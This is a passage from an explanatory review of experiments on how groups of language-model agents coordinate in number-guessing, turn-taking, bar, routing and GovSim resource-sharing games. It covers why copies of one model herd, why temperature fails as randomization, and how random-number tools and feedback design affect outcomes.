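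Combining models made the agents more varied but no better at coordinating. With numerical feedback, mixed groups of Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek agents solved 6 of 44 small-group games (14%) and none of the larger ones. Small groups that used just one of these models solved between 41% and 70%. Agents running the same model may have an advantage because they can rely on each other to make an equal share of a correction. In one two-player game, a DeepSeek agent that learned the total was 34 too low raised its guess from 25 to 42, half of the correction. A partner running a different model might not make up the other half.

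### Training agents to hold still

Because the models changed their guesses so often, Maini and colleagues trained one, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, to change less. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. An answer could earn a reward only if the agent kept its previous guess and gave a coherent reason. The probability of keeping a guess rose from near 0 to near 100% during training. Partly trained versions, which sometimes kept their guesses, often solved the most games and needed the fewest rounds.

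A simplified case shows why an intermediate level works best. Suppose five players each respond to feedback with probability q, and anyone who responds corrects the whole error. The group succeeds in the next round if exactly one player responds, which has a probability of

5q(1 − q)⁴

If each of five agents responds independently with probability q, the probability that exactly one responds is zero when q is 0 or 1. It is highest, at about 41%, when q = 1/5. The calculation is the same as in Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma, where exactly one of 20 people had to reply.

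The partly trained agents may therefore have improved without dividing into roles. If all copies keep their guesses with the same probability, some will keep them and others will change them in any one round, but nothing makes the same agents keep theirs every time. Maini and colleagues report how often trained agents kept their guesses and how well their groups did, which isn't enough to tell whether the same agents kept theirs each round.

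### Personas as starting points

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) used the same number game to look for differences between individual agents. His main experiments used 200 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents for each of three prompts. The agents learned only whether the group's total was too high or too low, and did not know how many others were playing. All three prompts told them to start by guessing the midpoint of the possible range.

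The plain prompt contained only the game and this advice. A second prompt gave each agent a persona, such as a Serbian engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. A third added an instruction to consider what roles the other agents might be playing and to complement them.

Riedl scored each guess by how far it was above or below an equal share of the hidden number. He then tested whether a statistical model fitted a group's scores better if each agent had its own average, and better still if each also had its own trend. He counted a group as differentiated if either addition was significant at the 5% level.

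More GPT-4.1 groups were differentiated with personas than without them, and the instruction to think about others increased the number further. But the three prompts did not produce significantly different success rates. Riedl's smaller experiments with other models show even more clearly that differences between agents need not help the group:

| Model | Differentiated groups: plain / persona / persona and others | Groups that found the number: plain / persona / persona and others |
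|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% / 92% / 80% | 11% / 14% / 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68% / 77% / 86% | 53% / 59% / 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64% / 77% / 86% | 60% / 75% / 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 89% / 94% / 97% | 51% / 71% / 58% |

With the plain prompt, 86% of the groups on the smallest Llama model were differentiated, but only 11% found the number. Most of the failures came from totals that swung between too high and too low. Three of the four models did best with personas alone. For two of those three, Gemini and Qwen3, the extra instruction to complement the other agents increased differentiation but reduced success.

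The high figures for plain prompts are probably due to drift. An agent tends to guess close to its last guess, so if random sampling makes it guess a little high in round 2, it may stay high for several rounds. Riedl's statistical model assumes that the part of each guess it doesn't explain is independent from round to round, so this drift can appear in the results as a stable difference between agents. Riedl also attributes the differences in plain GPT-4.1 groups to random noise and temporary drift, and argues that personas make the differences stable. He supports this with further tests in which he shuffled agents' guesses and removed time trends. These tests suggest that different rates of learning can't fully explain the results.

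The personas did not tell anyone to guess high or low, so the agents at least worked out for themselves how an engineer or a rancher would guess. Neither individual personas nor the diversity of a group's personas significantly affected success. Riedl concludes that agents need some marker to build their differences on, whatever its content. If that is right, a plain number might do just as well, and agents that knew the size of their group could also use their numbers to take turns. Riedl did not test agents given only numbers.

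Riedl measured how well the current guesses of any three agents predicted the group's next error. They were predictive only under the third prompt, which told agents to think about others. However, three agents' guesses typically predicted the error no better than those of the most informative pair among them. Riedl takes this as a sign that the groups' stability came from agents aligning with one another in pairs. Such alignment falls well short of ten agents specialising in complementary jobs, although he also describes these groups as having complementary roles. The prompt asked agents to complement one another, so even a clear division of roles would have been partly a result of the instructions.

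An analysis of whether thinking about others improved success indirectly, through coordination, gave a borderline result (p = 0.053). Of these language-model experiments, Riedl's persona groups therefore provide the best evidence of lasting differences between agents, but only weak evidence that the differences help.

Thinking about others sometimes stopped agents from answering. Qwen3 agents could get stuck alternating between searching for the midpoint and adjusting to the others. Many recognised that the group was oscillating but could not settle on a response. Riedl reduced the problem by telling them to repeat their last guess if they had re-evaluated it more than once. This instruction was the same for every agent and did not specify which of them should keep their guess.

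### Taking turns

Agents can also divide roles over time. If two players alternate, both fill each role equally often in the long run, so comparing their overall rates would not reveal the arrangement.

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models take turns in the game Battle of the Sexes. Two players each choose one of two options and earn something only if they choose the same one, but each prefers a different option. Unlike the bar game, this game rewards matching, but in both games taking turns is the obvious way to be fair. People who play Battle of the Sexes repeatedly often alternate.

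Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 for ten rounds with a simple program that alternated between the options. GPT-4 did not alternate but kept choosing the option it preferred, so their choices matched only about half the time. When also asked to predict the program's next move, GPT-4 did so correctly from round 5 onwards, so it could recognise the pattern but was not using it. When it had to make the prediction before choosing, it began to alternate in round 6.

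The set-up may have contributed to GPT-4's failure to take turns unprompted. The model had to answer with a single token, roughly one short word, which left it no room to reason first. Asking it to predict the other player's move made it write out that missing step, and it could then take turns.

Somewhat newer models gave mixed results in the same game. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to perfect coordination by the final rounds and GPT-4o reached a moderate level, while the largest Llama 3.1 model remained largely uncoordinated. Coordination here means only that the players chose the same option, so the score doesn't show whether they took turns or one of them gave in every time.

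The alternation measures that Papadopoulos and colleagues propose would distinguish those two cases. In their game, several players compete for one prize per round. The measures slide a window over the record of play, with as many rounds in the window as there are players. A window gets the maximum score if each player wins alone exactly once in it. Suppose players A and B win in the order AAABBB. Each has three wins, so the totals look fair, but only one of the five two-round windows contains a win for each player, compared with all five if the order is ABABAB.

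Papadopoulos and colleagues tested Q-learning agents, not language models. These are simple programs that keep a table of how well each action has paid off in each situation and learn by trial and error. The results are not direct evidence about copies of GPT or Claude, but they show how misleading the usual scores can be. A group of three agents split wins almost equally, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 1 is completely fair. But the same group scored 0.14 on the main alternation measure, compared with 0.36 for players who acted at random. Ten agents that could remember who won the previous round took turns about as well as a group in which two players alternate perfectly and eight never win. Random play was equivalent to about three alternating players.

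None of the language-model experiments described here meets all three conditions for role division. The most promising case is still the best GPT-4o run on GAMA-Bench, in which attendance was too steady to have come from independent random choices. Its ten agents had no personas and could not talk. If the same six agents went nearly every time, the group had divided into regulars and stay-at-homes, but if the visitors changed and each agent went about 12 times in 20 rounds, they may have been taking turns. A list of who went in each round would show which happened.

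## Do mixed models, added randomness or better feedback help?

If copies of a model crowd together because they respond alike to the same information, making them respond differently should help. A designer could mix models from several developers, have agents choose at random, or change what agents learn about earlier rounds. Researchers have tested randomness on models released in 2026, but the main experiment with mixed models used much smaller and older ones. The most detailed study of feedback used GPT-4o, from 2024.

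### Seven small models and a crossover

Mixing models makes overload more common when a resource is scarce and less common when it is plentiful, according to Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*. Johnson's seven agents share a resource with between one and six places. Two of them run on the same GPT-2 model and the others on five different models, all with between 124 million and 410 million parameters. In each round:

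1. The model receives the recent attendance figures, such as "3,1,2,4,", and assigns a probability to each number that could come next.
2. Outside code adds up the probabilities of the numbers that are within capacity. The sum, x, is the model's forecast of the chance that there will be room.
3. The code adjusts x using the agent's disposition, d, a number from 0 to 1. The agent's probability of going becomes dx + (1 − d)(1 − x), so an agent with d = 1 follows its forecast and one with d = 0 does the opposite.
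4. The code makes a random draw with that probability to decide whether the agent goes.

The models only continue a string of digits. They are not given the rules, and the code does everything else, including making the decisions. The payoffs are the same as in the three- and four-agent bar games, where agents who stay home win only if the bar is overloaded.

Johnson compares five levels of sophistication:

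| Level | Models | Dispositions | Source of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Identical" | None needed | Calculation |
| 2 | Identical | Change over time | Calculation |
| 3 | Mixed | All agents follow their forecasts | 20 runs of 500 rounds |
| 4 | Mixed | Change over time | 20 runs of 500 rounds |
| 5 | Mixed | Change over time, with a rule that forms tribes | 20 runs of 500 rounds |

When capacity was less than half the number of agents, level 1 had the least overload and level 2 the most. Levels 4 and 5 had almost no overload when capacity was more than about 60% of the number of agents. All five curves cross where capacity is about half the number of agents.

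Johnson calculates level 1 as seven independent coin flips, each with a probability of C/N (capacity divided by the number of agents), rather than by running a group of identical language models. Comparing level 1 with mixed models therefore doesn't isolate the effect of mixing, because the coins' probability is set by the capacity, while the mixed agents' choices depend on forecasts and dispositions. A fair test would put seven copies of GPT-2 through the same four steps.

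The crossover may also have a simpler cause than diversity. At levels 4 and 5, the dispositions start out evenly spaced from 0 to 1, so they average ½. If all the models made the same forecast x, the agents' average probability of going would be

½x + ½(1 − x) = ½

That holds whatever the capacity is. To see what follows, compare seven coins tuned to the capacity with seven fair coins:

| Places | Overload if each agent goes with probability C/7 | Overload if each goes with probability ½ |
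|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The two columns cross between three and four places, as Johnson's curves do, even though no language models are involved. With one place, Johnson reports 91.5% overload at level 5, close to the 94% for fair coins. This suggests that the crossover mostly reflects a group that sends about half its members regardless of capacity, though this account leaves out later changes in the dispositions and doesn't cover level 3.

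Levels 2 and 4 are a better comparison because the agents adapt at both levels. Under scarcity, the mixed models had less overload than the identical ones, so diversity helped in this comparison. However, it still compares a calculated result with an experimental one.

The tribes come from more added code, which groups agents with similar dispositions and lets them defect when their loyalty is low. Seven agents typically ended up in two opposing tribes of three, with one agent left on its own. Johnson argues that tribes limit how many agents can move together. In groups of 15, the tribe code reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points when there were places for 40% of the agents, but increased it by 8.9 points when there were places for 67%. Johnson acknowledges that it is an open question whether agents would form such groups by themselves.

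So the advice that seven electric cars sharing two chargers should run "identical cheap firmware" holds only if the firmware makes each car try to charge with a probability of 2/7, independently of the others. Setting that probability requires the number of cars and chargers, which Johnson's agents do not have.

Johnson cites the bar experiments with GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as evidence that larger models have the same trouble, but those experiments did not isolate the effect of mixing models. In the number-guessing game, mixed groups of larger models did worse than groups that used one model. In the road experiments, mixing could help only if the models tended to choose different roads. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash both usually avoided the road that a tip named, so a group of both models would probably still crowd onto the other road.

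### Why temperature is not a mixed strategy

Fifty copies of a model don't need different personalities if each can choose at random with a suitable probability. Raising the temperature might seem to be enough, since language models already produce their text by random sampling.

A model gives each possible next token a score. If the scores of two options differ by g, sampling at temperature T picks the higher-scoring one with odds of e^(g/T) to 1. To pick that option 70% of the time, a player needs odds of 7 to 3, so g/T has to be about 0.85. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found gaps of 14 or more in GPT-4o on some tasks. With a gap of 14, that mix would require a temperature of about 17, but the service allows at most 2, where the odds are still about 1,100 to 1.

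A higher temperature also affects every token, including those that format the answer. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) tried temperatures as high as 10 in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*. The models' choices still failed statistical tests for the requested distribution, and many answers no longer followed the required format. Temperature gives even less control over a reasoning model, which may settle on its choice long before writing the answer.

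When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose A with a probability of 0.7 and B with 0.3, it chose A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the probabilities, it always chose B. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. So the model interpreted the instruction correctly but couldn't carry it out one choice at a time.

Training models to follow instructions seems to make them worse at matching a requested distribution. Jang and colleagues measured how much probability would have to move to turn a model's actual choices into the requested distribution. The average was 0.20 for the base version of Qwen2.5 7B and 0.54 for the instruction-trained version. They found smaller increases in Llama and Mistral models.

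The problem persists in newer models. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) told six models to choose between two letters with stated probabilities ranging from 1% to 99%. Three were commercial models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash) and three had openly available weights, and all six reasoned before answering. Their choice rates differed from the stated probabilities by 15.5 to 18.7 percentage points on average. An agent that always picked the likelier letter, and split its choices evenly when the two were equally likely, would differ by 15.4 points.

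Claude and Gemini picked the likelier letter every time. If 100 copies of Claude Haiku 5.5 responded the same way when told to go to the bar with a probability of 2/3, all 100 would go, and with a probability of 1/3, none would.

None of Foster's three commercial models is its developer's most powerful, but a stronger model did badly on a similar task. Gu and colleagues told Gemini 3.1 Pro to inspect one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability so that an attacker couldn't exploit it. Over 1,024 calls, it chose server C about 70% of the time, server B about 30%, and the other two almost never. An attacker who noticed this would succeed 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% if the model chose evenly. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) tested 11 models on 15 distributions and also concluded that they have no working internal way to sample.

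Telling a model to reason through a random procedure doesn't solve the problem, since the model has to make up the random numbers. In an example from *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025), a Llama 3.1 model has to output 1 with a probability of 0.75. It proposes to flip a coin three times and output 1 unless all three land heads, which would make the probability 0.875. It then writes "Assuming the flips are: tails, heads, tails" and outputs 1.

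Showing a model its own past choices improves the average but makes the sequence too regular. In another of Foster's tests, the models made ten choices in a row and could see their earlier ones. When the letters were equally likely, five of the six models switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive choices. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, while coin flips would do so in about 12. Copies that start on the same road and then alternate would crowd one road on Monday and the other on Tuesday, even though each copy uses both equally.

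### Letting code make the draw

A random-number tool solved most of the problem in Foster's letter-choosing task. When the models could request a random number between 0 and 1, their average error fell to between 0.9 and 3.0 percentage points, about what perfect randomization would produce in samples of that size.

However, models don't always use the tool when they choose their own strategy. Foster also had the models play matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Foster raised the first player's prize for matching on one option, Top. In equilibrium, that player should still choose Top only half the time, because the other player could exploit any other rate. Without the tool, all six models chose Top in at least 95% of games when its prize was largest. The models came from five developers, so mixing them would not have made the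 choices much more varied.

With the tool available, Claude Haiku drew a number in nearly every game, and an opponent could not measurably profit from its habits. Gemini drew one in every game when the prizes for matching were equal, but in only 38% of games when the prize for Top was largest. Gemma 4 used the tool even less often in games with unequal prizes. In one reply without the tool, it noted that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, but chose Top, saying it had to pick one.

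The source of the random numbers also matters when many copies act at once. Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run code to make random choices. Separate calls often returned the same value, probably because the code environment used a fixed seed, the number from which a program generates all its random values. Copies that drew their numbers this way would often make the same choice. Telling the model to seed from the clock helped, but calls made at almost the same moment could still favor certain numbers. They recommend a shared sampler that keeps track of its state between calls.

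In a more reliable design, the model gives only a probability and ordinary code makes the draw. In Jang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o described distributions much more accurately than it sampled from them, with average errors of 0.03 and 0.52 respectively. Drawing in code also has advantages over flipping a fixed share of decisions at random, as in some of the bar experiments, because such flips push every agent's probability towards one half regardless of capacity.

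Even when copies of a model draw independently, attendance varies widely if their shared probability of attending changes a lot from week to week. If that probability alternates between 0.4 and 0.8 for 100 copies, attendance averages 60 but has a standard deviation of about 20, four times what it would be at a steady 0.6.

### Slowing the reaction down

Sun and Li (2025), in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling*, prevent such swings by taking the size of each adjustment out of the model's hands. They use one DeepSeek-V3.1 agent to represent all the drivers making the same journey. Each day the agent sees the travel times and flags the routes it would like to use more often. A fixed rule then raises the flagged routes' combined probability from s to

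(1 − η)s + η

The step size η shrinks as the days pass. If drivers are split evenly between two routes and the agent flags the first, the first route's share rises to 67% on the first day, when η is 1/3. After 47 days, η is 1/50, and flagging the first route from the same even split would raise its share only to 51%.

Sun and Li tested this on three standard road networks over 50 simulated days. Traffic settled close to equilibrium after about ten days. In two other versions, the model chose the new probabilities itself. Traffic kept oscillating in both, except on the largest network, where one of them quickly settled near equilibrium.

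Traffic probably settled mainly because of the shrinking step. When Sun and Li replaced the model's judgment with a rule that always flagged the fastest route, traffic settled about as quickly and steadily. But with such small steps, drivers who barely adjust after day 47 would respond slowly if a road closed on day 48.

Sun and Li set the traffic on each route equal to the probability of choosing it, as if there were infinitely many drivers, so this experiment did not test separate random draws. With 50 actual agents, attendance would still vary as it does with coin tosses, and the design would work only if the agents' draws were independent.

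### What the agents learn from the last round

Changing the feedback is a simpler remedy, since it leaves the model and its choices alone. Goodyear and colleagues had 18 GPT-4o agents choose routes for 40 rounds, and tested eight ways of presenting the history. In the first of their two games, drivers on either of two routes lost 210 points plus 10 for every driver on that route. At equilibrium, nine drivers take each route and everyone loses 300 points.

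Average use of each route was a poor guide to how well the agents did. When the prompt contained the full running conversation, each route averaged about nine drivers over the whole game. But in a typical round only about 15% of the agents took the less-used route, so the crowd must have moved back and forth. When the prompt contained a compact summary instead, about 40% took the less-used route, and the agents' average regret was four to five times lower. These agents also generally moved closer to equilibrium as the game went on, while agents with the full conversation showed no clear trend.

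With summaries, 40% of drivers took the less-used route, compared with an ideal of 50%. If 18 drivers each tossed a fair coin, about 41% would take the less-used route on average. So summaries largely eliminated the herding, but the group did not do noticeably better than chance.

It isn't clear why summaries helped. Goodyear and colleagues suggest that agents with the full conversation reacted mainly to the last round. In one reply, an agent predicted that drivers would leave the crowded route for the other one, then decided to make the same switch. But the full conversation also included the agent's own earlier replies, which the summaries left out, and agents may have repeated their old reasoning because they reread it. Testing agents with the complete results but none of their replies would help separate these explanations.

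Showing regret instead of payoffs made little consistent difference in this game, where neither route is better at equilibrium. It mattered more when a second game added a bridge between the two routes. Taking the bridge is never worse for an individual driver, but if all 18 take it, each pays 360 instead of 300. When the prompt included the full conversation, payoffs and everyone's choices, fewer than five agents took the bridge on average. When the prompt summarized only an agent's own choices and regret, an average of 17.7 took it, compared with 14.8 people in the original experiment. The clearer feedback helped agents find the best route for themselves but left the group worse off.

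## Do groups of one model use up a shared resource?

Unlike in the bar and road games, copies of one model that share a lake can all act alike and still do well, as long as each takes few enough fish. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation) to test whether language models show this restraint. Most of the models they tested emptied the lake within two months. Groups of newer models keep the lake stocked for longer, but many still use up the fish.

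### Five agents and a lake

Five agents running on the same model play fishermen called John, Kate, Jack, Emma and Luke. They are told that the lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, that the fish left at the end of each month double up to that limit, and that a ton of fish earns $1,000. Each fisherman's goal is to earn as much as possible over many months. The agents aren't told that the program stops after 12 months, so they have no reason to catch all the remaining fish in the last one.

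Each month has five steps:

1. Each agent privately chooses how much to catch.
2. The program removes all the catches at once. If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, it hands out the fish one unit at a time to random agents until none are left.
3. A mayor announces how much each agent caught, and the agents discuss it in a group chat.
4. Each agent writes down what it wants to remember and draws general lessons from its memories, which the program can add to later prompts.
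5. The remaining fish double.

Piatti and colleagues set the temperature to zero, and in the first month the five agents' prompts differ only in the names. The agents also make their first catch before any of them has spoken.

Two other scenarios use the same numbers with different stories. In the pasture scenario, shepherds share 100 hectares of grass, and each flock eats one hectare a month. In the pollution scenario, factory owners share a river, and each pallet of widgets they produce pollutes 1% of its water. The remaining grass or clean water doubles every month, like the fish.

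If h is the stock at the start of a month and H is the group's total catch, the next month's stock is

min(100, 2(h − H))

The stock holds steady if each agent takes a tenth of it a month, which is half in total. Starting from a full lake, that is 10 tons per agent a month, or 120 tons over 12 months.

Suppose instead that the agents together take 75% of the stock each month. A quarter is left and doubles, so the stock halves every month:

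100 → 50 → 25 → 12.5 → 6.25 → 3.1

In GovSim, a stock below 5 tons counts as a collapse and fishing ends, so the fifth month is the last. By then, each agent has caught about 29 tons.

Even a small excess empties the lake if nobody corrects it. If each agent takes 11 tons every month, the stock falls from 100 to 90, 70 and then 30, and in the fourth month the agents take everything that is left. The loss doubles each month because fewer fish remain to breed. A group that notices in time can recover, since two months without fishing bring a stock of 25 back to 100. A group that empties the lake in its first month cannot recover, and its agents have no chance to talk before the fish are gone.

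Piatti and colleagues measure the outcome in several ways:

- **Survival time** is the number of months, up to 12, for which the stock stays above 5.
- **Survival rate** is the share of runs that last all 12 months.
- **Gain** is an agent's total catch. Sustainable fishing gives at most 120 per agent.
- **Efficiency** is the group's total catch as a percentage of that sustainable maximum.
- **Equality** is 100% minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It is 100% if all five agents catch the same amount and 20% if one agent catches everything.
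- **Over-usage** is the share of individual catches above the sustainable limit.

### Which groups survived in 2024

Only five models ever kept a resource going for 12 months. Each model had five runs per scenario:

| Model | Fishery runs survived | Pasture runs survived | Pollution runs survived | Survival rate | Average survival time | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 2 | 53% | 9.3 months | 66 |
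| Claude 3 Opus | 3 | 4 | 0 | 47% | 6.9 months | 59 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5 | 0 | 1 | 40% | 6.6 months | 62 |
| Qwen 110B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 20% | 4.5 months | 36 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7% | 3.9 months | 32 |

The other eleven models, including GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and every Llama model, averaged less than two months. Seven of them used up the resource in the first month of every run. With only 15 runs per model, chance could easily explain the gaps between the top three, but not the gap between them and the seven that failed in the first month every time.

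The groups that survived differed from the rest largely in their first catch. Groups that left most of the stock after it could discuss limits, and in most conversations the agents agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one. But discussion didn't always save a group that had taken too much at the start. GPT-4 Turbo's pasture groups lasted exactly two months, and their agents gained about 23 each. To reach those totals, the agents must have used more than 80 of the 100 hectares in the first month, talked about it, and then used nearly all the grass that had grown back.

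Surviving doesn't prove that a group worked out how much fish it could safely take. GPT-4o's groups survived every fishery run, but they gained only 71 tons per agent, which is about 6 tons a month when they could have taken 10. GPT-4o may have taken the figure of 6 from the prompt, where a worked example has five fishermen catching 30 tons in total, or 6 each. GPT-4 Turbo's agents came much closer to the limit in the fishery, gaining 109 tons each.

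The scenarios are mathematically identical, yet GPT-4 Turbo survived every fishery run and no pasture run. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because agents only have to think about fish, whereas the other scenarios involve two quantities, such as sheep and grass. This doesn't fit Claude 3 Opus, which did better in the pasture than in the fishery and emptied the river in the first month every time. The ability to work with these numbers therefore can't alone explain the outcomes.

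### The replication

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery with eight of the original models, running each three times. Each model survived or collapsed as it had in the original study. Of the four models they added, DeepSeek-V3 survived all its runs with a nearly perfect gain of 119 tons per agent, while GPT-4o-mini and two small Qwen2.5 models collapsed within two months.

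The survival results are more reliable than some of the other figures. For GPT-3.5, the replication gives a survival time of one month and a gain of 29.3 tons per agent, which would mean that five agents took 147 tons from a lake that held 100. The two studies also seem to have calculated over-usage differently. With five agents and one month of fishing, over-usage has to be a multiple of 20%, but the original study gives exactly 35.7% for several such groups, while the replication gives 100% for some similar groups. It is safer not to compare these percentages between the studies.

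Curvo and colleagues also tested a version of the fishery game set in a house that fills up with trash. Each agent decides how much trash to remove, which lowers its own payoff, and the house becomes unlivable if too much piles up. They describe this version as mathematically equivalent to the fishery, yet most models that had emptied the lake, including GPT-4o-mini, kept the house livable in every run. They relate this to loss aversion, people's tendency to try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. A simpler explanation is that models tend to pick large numbers, which destroys the lake when they are removing fish but cleans the house when they are removing trash.

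### Newer models

Collapse is no longer the usual outcome in the fishery, at least for agents that can talk to each other. The best evidence is Rehm's *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026). Rehm mainly studied agents that write and vote on their own laws, but also ran groups that could talk without making laws. Rehm ran these groups with eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, Qwen 3.5 122B and Mistral Large 3, five times per model.

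In the version with a constant capacity of 100, 29 of the 40 runs (72.5%) reached the twelfth month with at least one agent still fishing. In the 2024 study, 16 of 80 fishery runs (20%) survived. The comparison is rough because Rehm changed the rules. Each agent needs seven units of fish a month, makes up any shortfall from its savings, and leaves the game for good if it can't. Needing only seven units might encourage an agent to take a modest catch, but the risk of elimination might encourage it to take a larger one. The lake also becomes easier to share once an agent has left.

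The lake could supply 50 units a month and the five agents together needed only 35, but only 21 of the 40 runs (52.5%) reached the end without anyone starving. In another eight runs, the lake lasted but at least one agent starved.

Rehm's groups did much worse when the lake's capacity gradually fell to 65. The lake could still provide just enough for everyone over the 12 months, but the agents had to build up savings in the good months without overfishing. Only eight of 40 groups reached the end, and only two of those kept all five agents alive. When the capacity fell to 56, which was too low to feed five agents from fishing alone, eight groups again reached the end, but at least one agent starved in each.

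Groups that can't talk still collapse regularly. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 50 GovSim games in each scenario with five copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, no discussion and a temperature of 0.7. With an ordinary prompt that asks the model to reason and then act, groups lasted an average of 5.6 months in the fishery, 2.6 in the pasture and 1.4 in the pollution scenario. In the pollution scenario, the five agents gained a total of 109 units, barely more than the 100 available at the start. This fairly small model would probably have done worse than Rehm's larger ones even with discussion, so the difference between the two studies doesn't show how much discussion helps.

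*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 and three other models in groups of three and five. It combined the GovSim measures into one score, so its results are hard to compare with survival rates. When agents in groups of three were told that all relations between them were neutral, the score fell in 11 of 12 comparisons with prompts that didn't mention relations. A model's GovSim result therefore depends partly on its prompt, as in the road games.

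These studies leave out the largest GPT and Claude models of 2026, and Rehm's main runs did not use extended reasoning. The newest and strongest models might handle the standard lake easily, but that would need testing. The 2024 finding that almost all models fail is out of date for the fishery, but newer models have been tested much less on the pasture and pollution scenarios.

### Is it greed?

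Emptying the lake leaves even a greedy agent worse off in the long run. Each agent gets 20 tons if the group takes everything in the first month, but could have had 120 if all five had fished sustainably. The goal set in the prompt is long-run income, so the agents that emptied the lake failed at their own goal as well as the group's.

An agent that expects the others to overfish has reason to overfish too. If the other four each ask for 25 tons, they can empty the lake themselves, and the fifth saves nothing by holding back. Emptying the lake can therefore be an equilibrium, unlike the warned agents' crowding onto one road. An agent may overfish because it is pessimistic about the others. If the others are copies of it, they would share that pessimism and act on it, making it self-fulfilling.

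Some groups emptied the lake but shared the fish equally. GPT-4o-mini's groups in the replication scored 100% for equality, with each agent gaining 20 tons, and Llama 2 70B did the same in all five of its original fishery runs. If the agents had asked for more than the lake held, random allocation would almost certainly have left them with unequal amounts. So each agent must have asked for 20 tons, an equal share of the lake's 100 tons. The agents may have divided 100 by five when they should have divided 50.

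The agents' own words don't show whether this was a mistake or a deliberate grab. In one of Curvo and colleagues' runs, a GPT-4o-mini agent fished alongside DeepSeek agents and took 20 tons in the first month. When a DeepSeek agent objected, the GPT-4o-mini agent said it had wanted to get ahead. It gave this reason only after being criticized, so the statement is weak evidence of its motive.

One of the five agents can cause a collapse alone, because a single agent can ask for all 100 tons. In the replication, the smallest Qwen2.5 model's groups had an over-usage of only 17% and an equality score of 32%, so one agent probably took most of the lake while the others took little. Even if a model usually picks a safe number, its group can still collapse when one copy gives a bad answer.

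### Can the models do the arithmetic?

Piatti and colleagues tested four abilities separately, with 150 problems for each test in which the stock varied between 10 and 100. They then compared each model's average score with its average survival time:

- **Forecasting.** If each fisherman catches a given amount, how many fish will there be next month? (R² = 0.69)
- **Finding the limit with help.** If everyone catches the same amount, what is the most each can take without shrinking the stock? (R² = 0.76)
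- **Finding the limit without help.** The question is the same but doesn't state that everyone catches the same amount, so the model has to assume something about the others. (R² = 0.82)
- **Choosing a catch.** How much would you catch this month? An answer is correct if it is within the sustainable limit. (R² = 0.92)

R² is the share of the differences in survival time between models that a straight-line relationship with the test score accounts for. All four values are high, but the scores of individual models in the fishery are more informative:

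| Model | Forecast | Limit, with help | Limit, without help | Sustainable catch | Survival time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 52% | 9% | 3% | 0% | 1.0 months |
| GPT-3.5 | 68% | 61% | 1% | 1% | 1.4 months |
| Llama 3 70B | 16% | 100% | 76% | 4% | 1.0 months |
| Qwen 110B | 78% | 94% | 66% | 45% | 6.6 months |
| Claude 3 Opus | 50% | 98% | 71% | 35% | 9.6 months |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 97% | 100% | 53% | 12.0 months |

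Claude 3 Haiku's inability to find the limit plausibly explains the collapse in its runs. GPT-3.5 often found the limit when told that everyone catches the same amount, but almost never otherwise. Llama 3 70B found it every time with this help and 76% of the time without, yet it chose a sustainable catch in only 4% of problems and emptied the lake in the first month of every run. Similarly, Claude 3 Opus found the limit at least 99% of the time in the pollution scenario but still used up the river in the first month.

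Some models could calculate the limit when asked but did not use it when they chose a catch. Similarly, GPT-4 did not take turns until it was asked to predict the other player's next move. Piatti and colleagues attribute most collapses to models being unable to work out how greedy actions affect the group in the long term. For Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Opus, a more accurate description is that they did not do a calculation they were capable of. Consistent with this, adding a sentence to the prompt that stated the limit and warned that the resource would shrink if everyone exceeded it lengthened survival by about four months on average.

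The highest correlation, for choosing a catch, is less informative than it looks because the test question is essentially the one agents answer in the first month of the game, with a different stock. Models that overfish in the test would be expected to overfish in the game too. But the correlation does suggest that a group's outcome depends heavily on what a single copy does by habit, before the agents have influenced one another.

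The test is also stricter than the first month of the game. At a stock of 30 tons, the limit is 3 tons per agent. A model that always caught 6 tons would fail the test at any stock below 60 tons but could fish safely from a full lake. This may explain how GPT-4o survived every fishery run although only 53% of its test answers were sustainable.

None of the four correlations shows that an ability causes survival. Stronger models tend to do better at most things, and more than half of the models compared lasted less than two months, so the correlations mostly reflect the difference between those models and a few stronger ones.

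### Do agents foresee what the others will take?

Yuan and colleagues argue that thinking about the other agents can make matters worse. In their view, an agent that predicts the others will harvest takes this as a reason to harvest first, and copies all make the same prediction. They tested three prompting methods that ask the model to predict the others:

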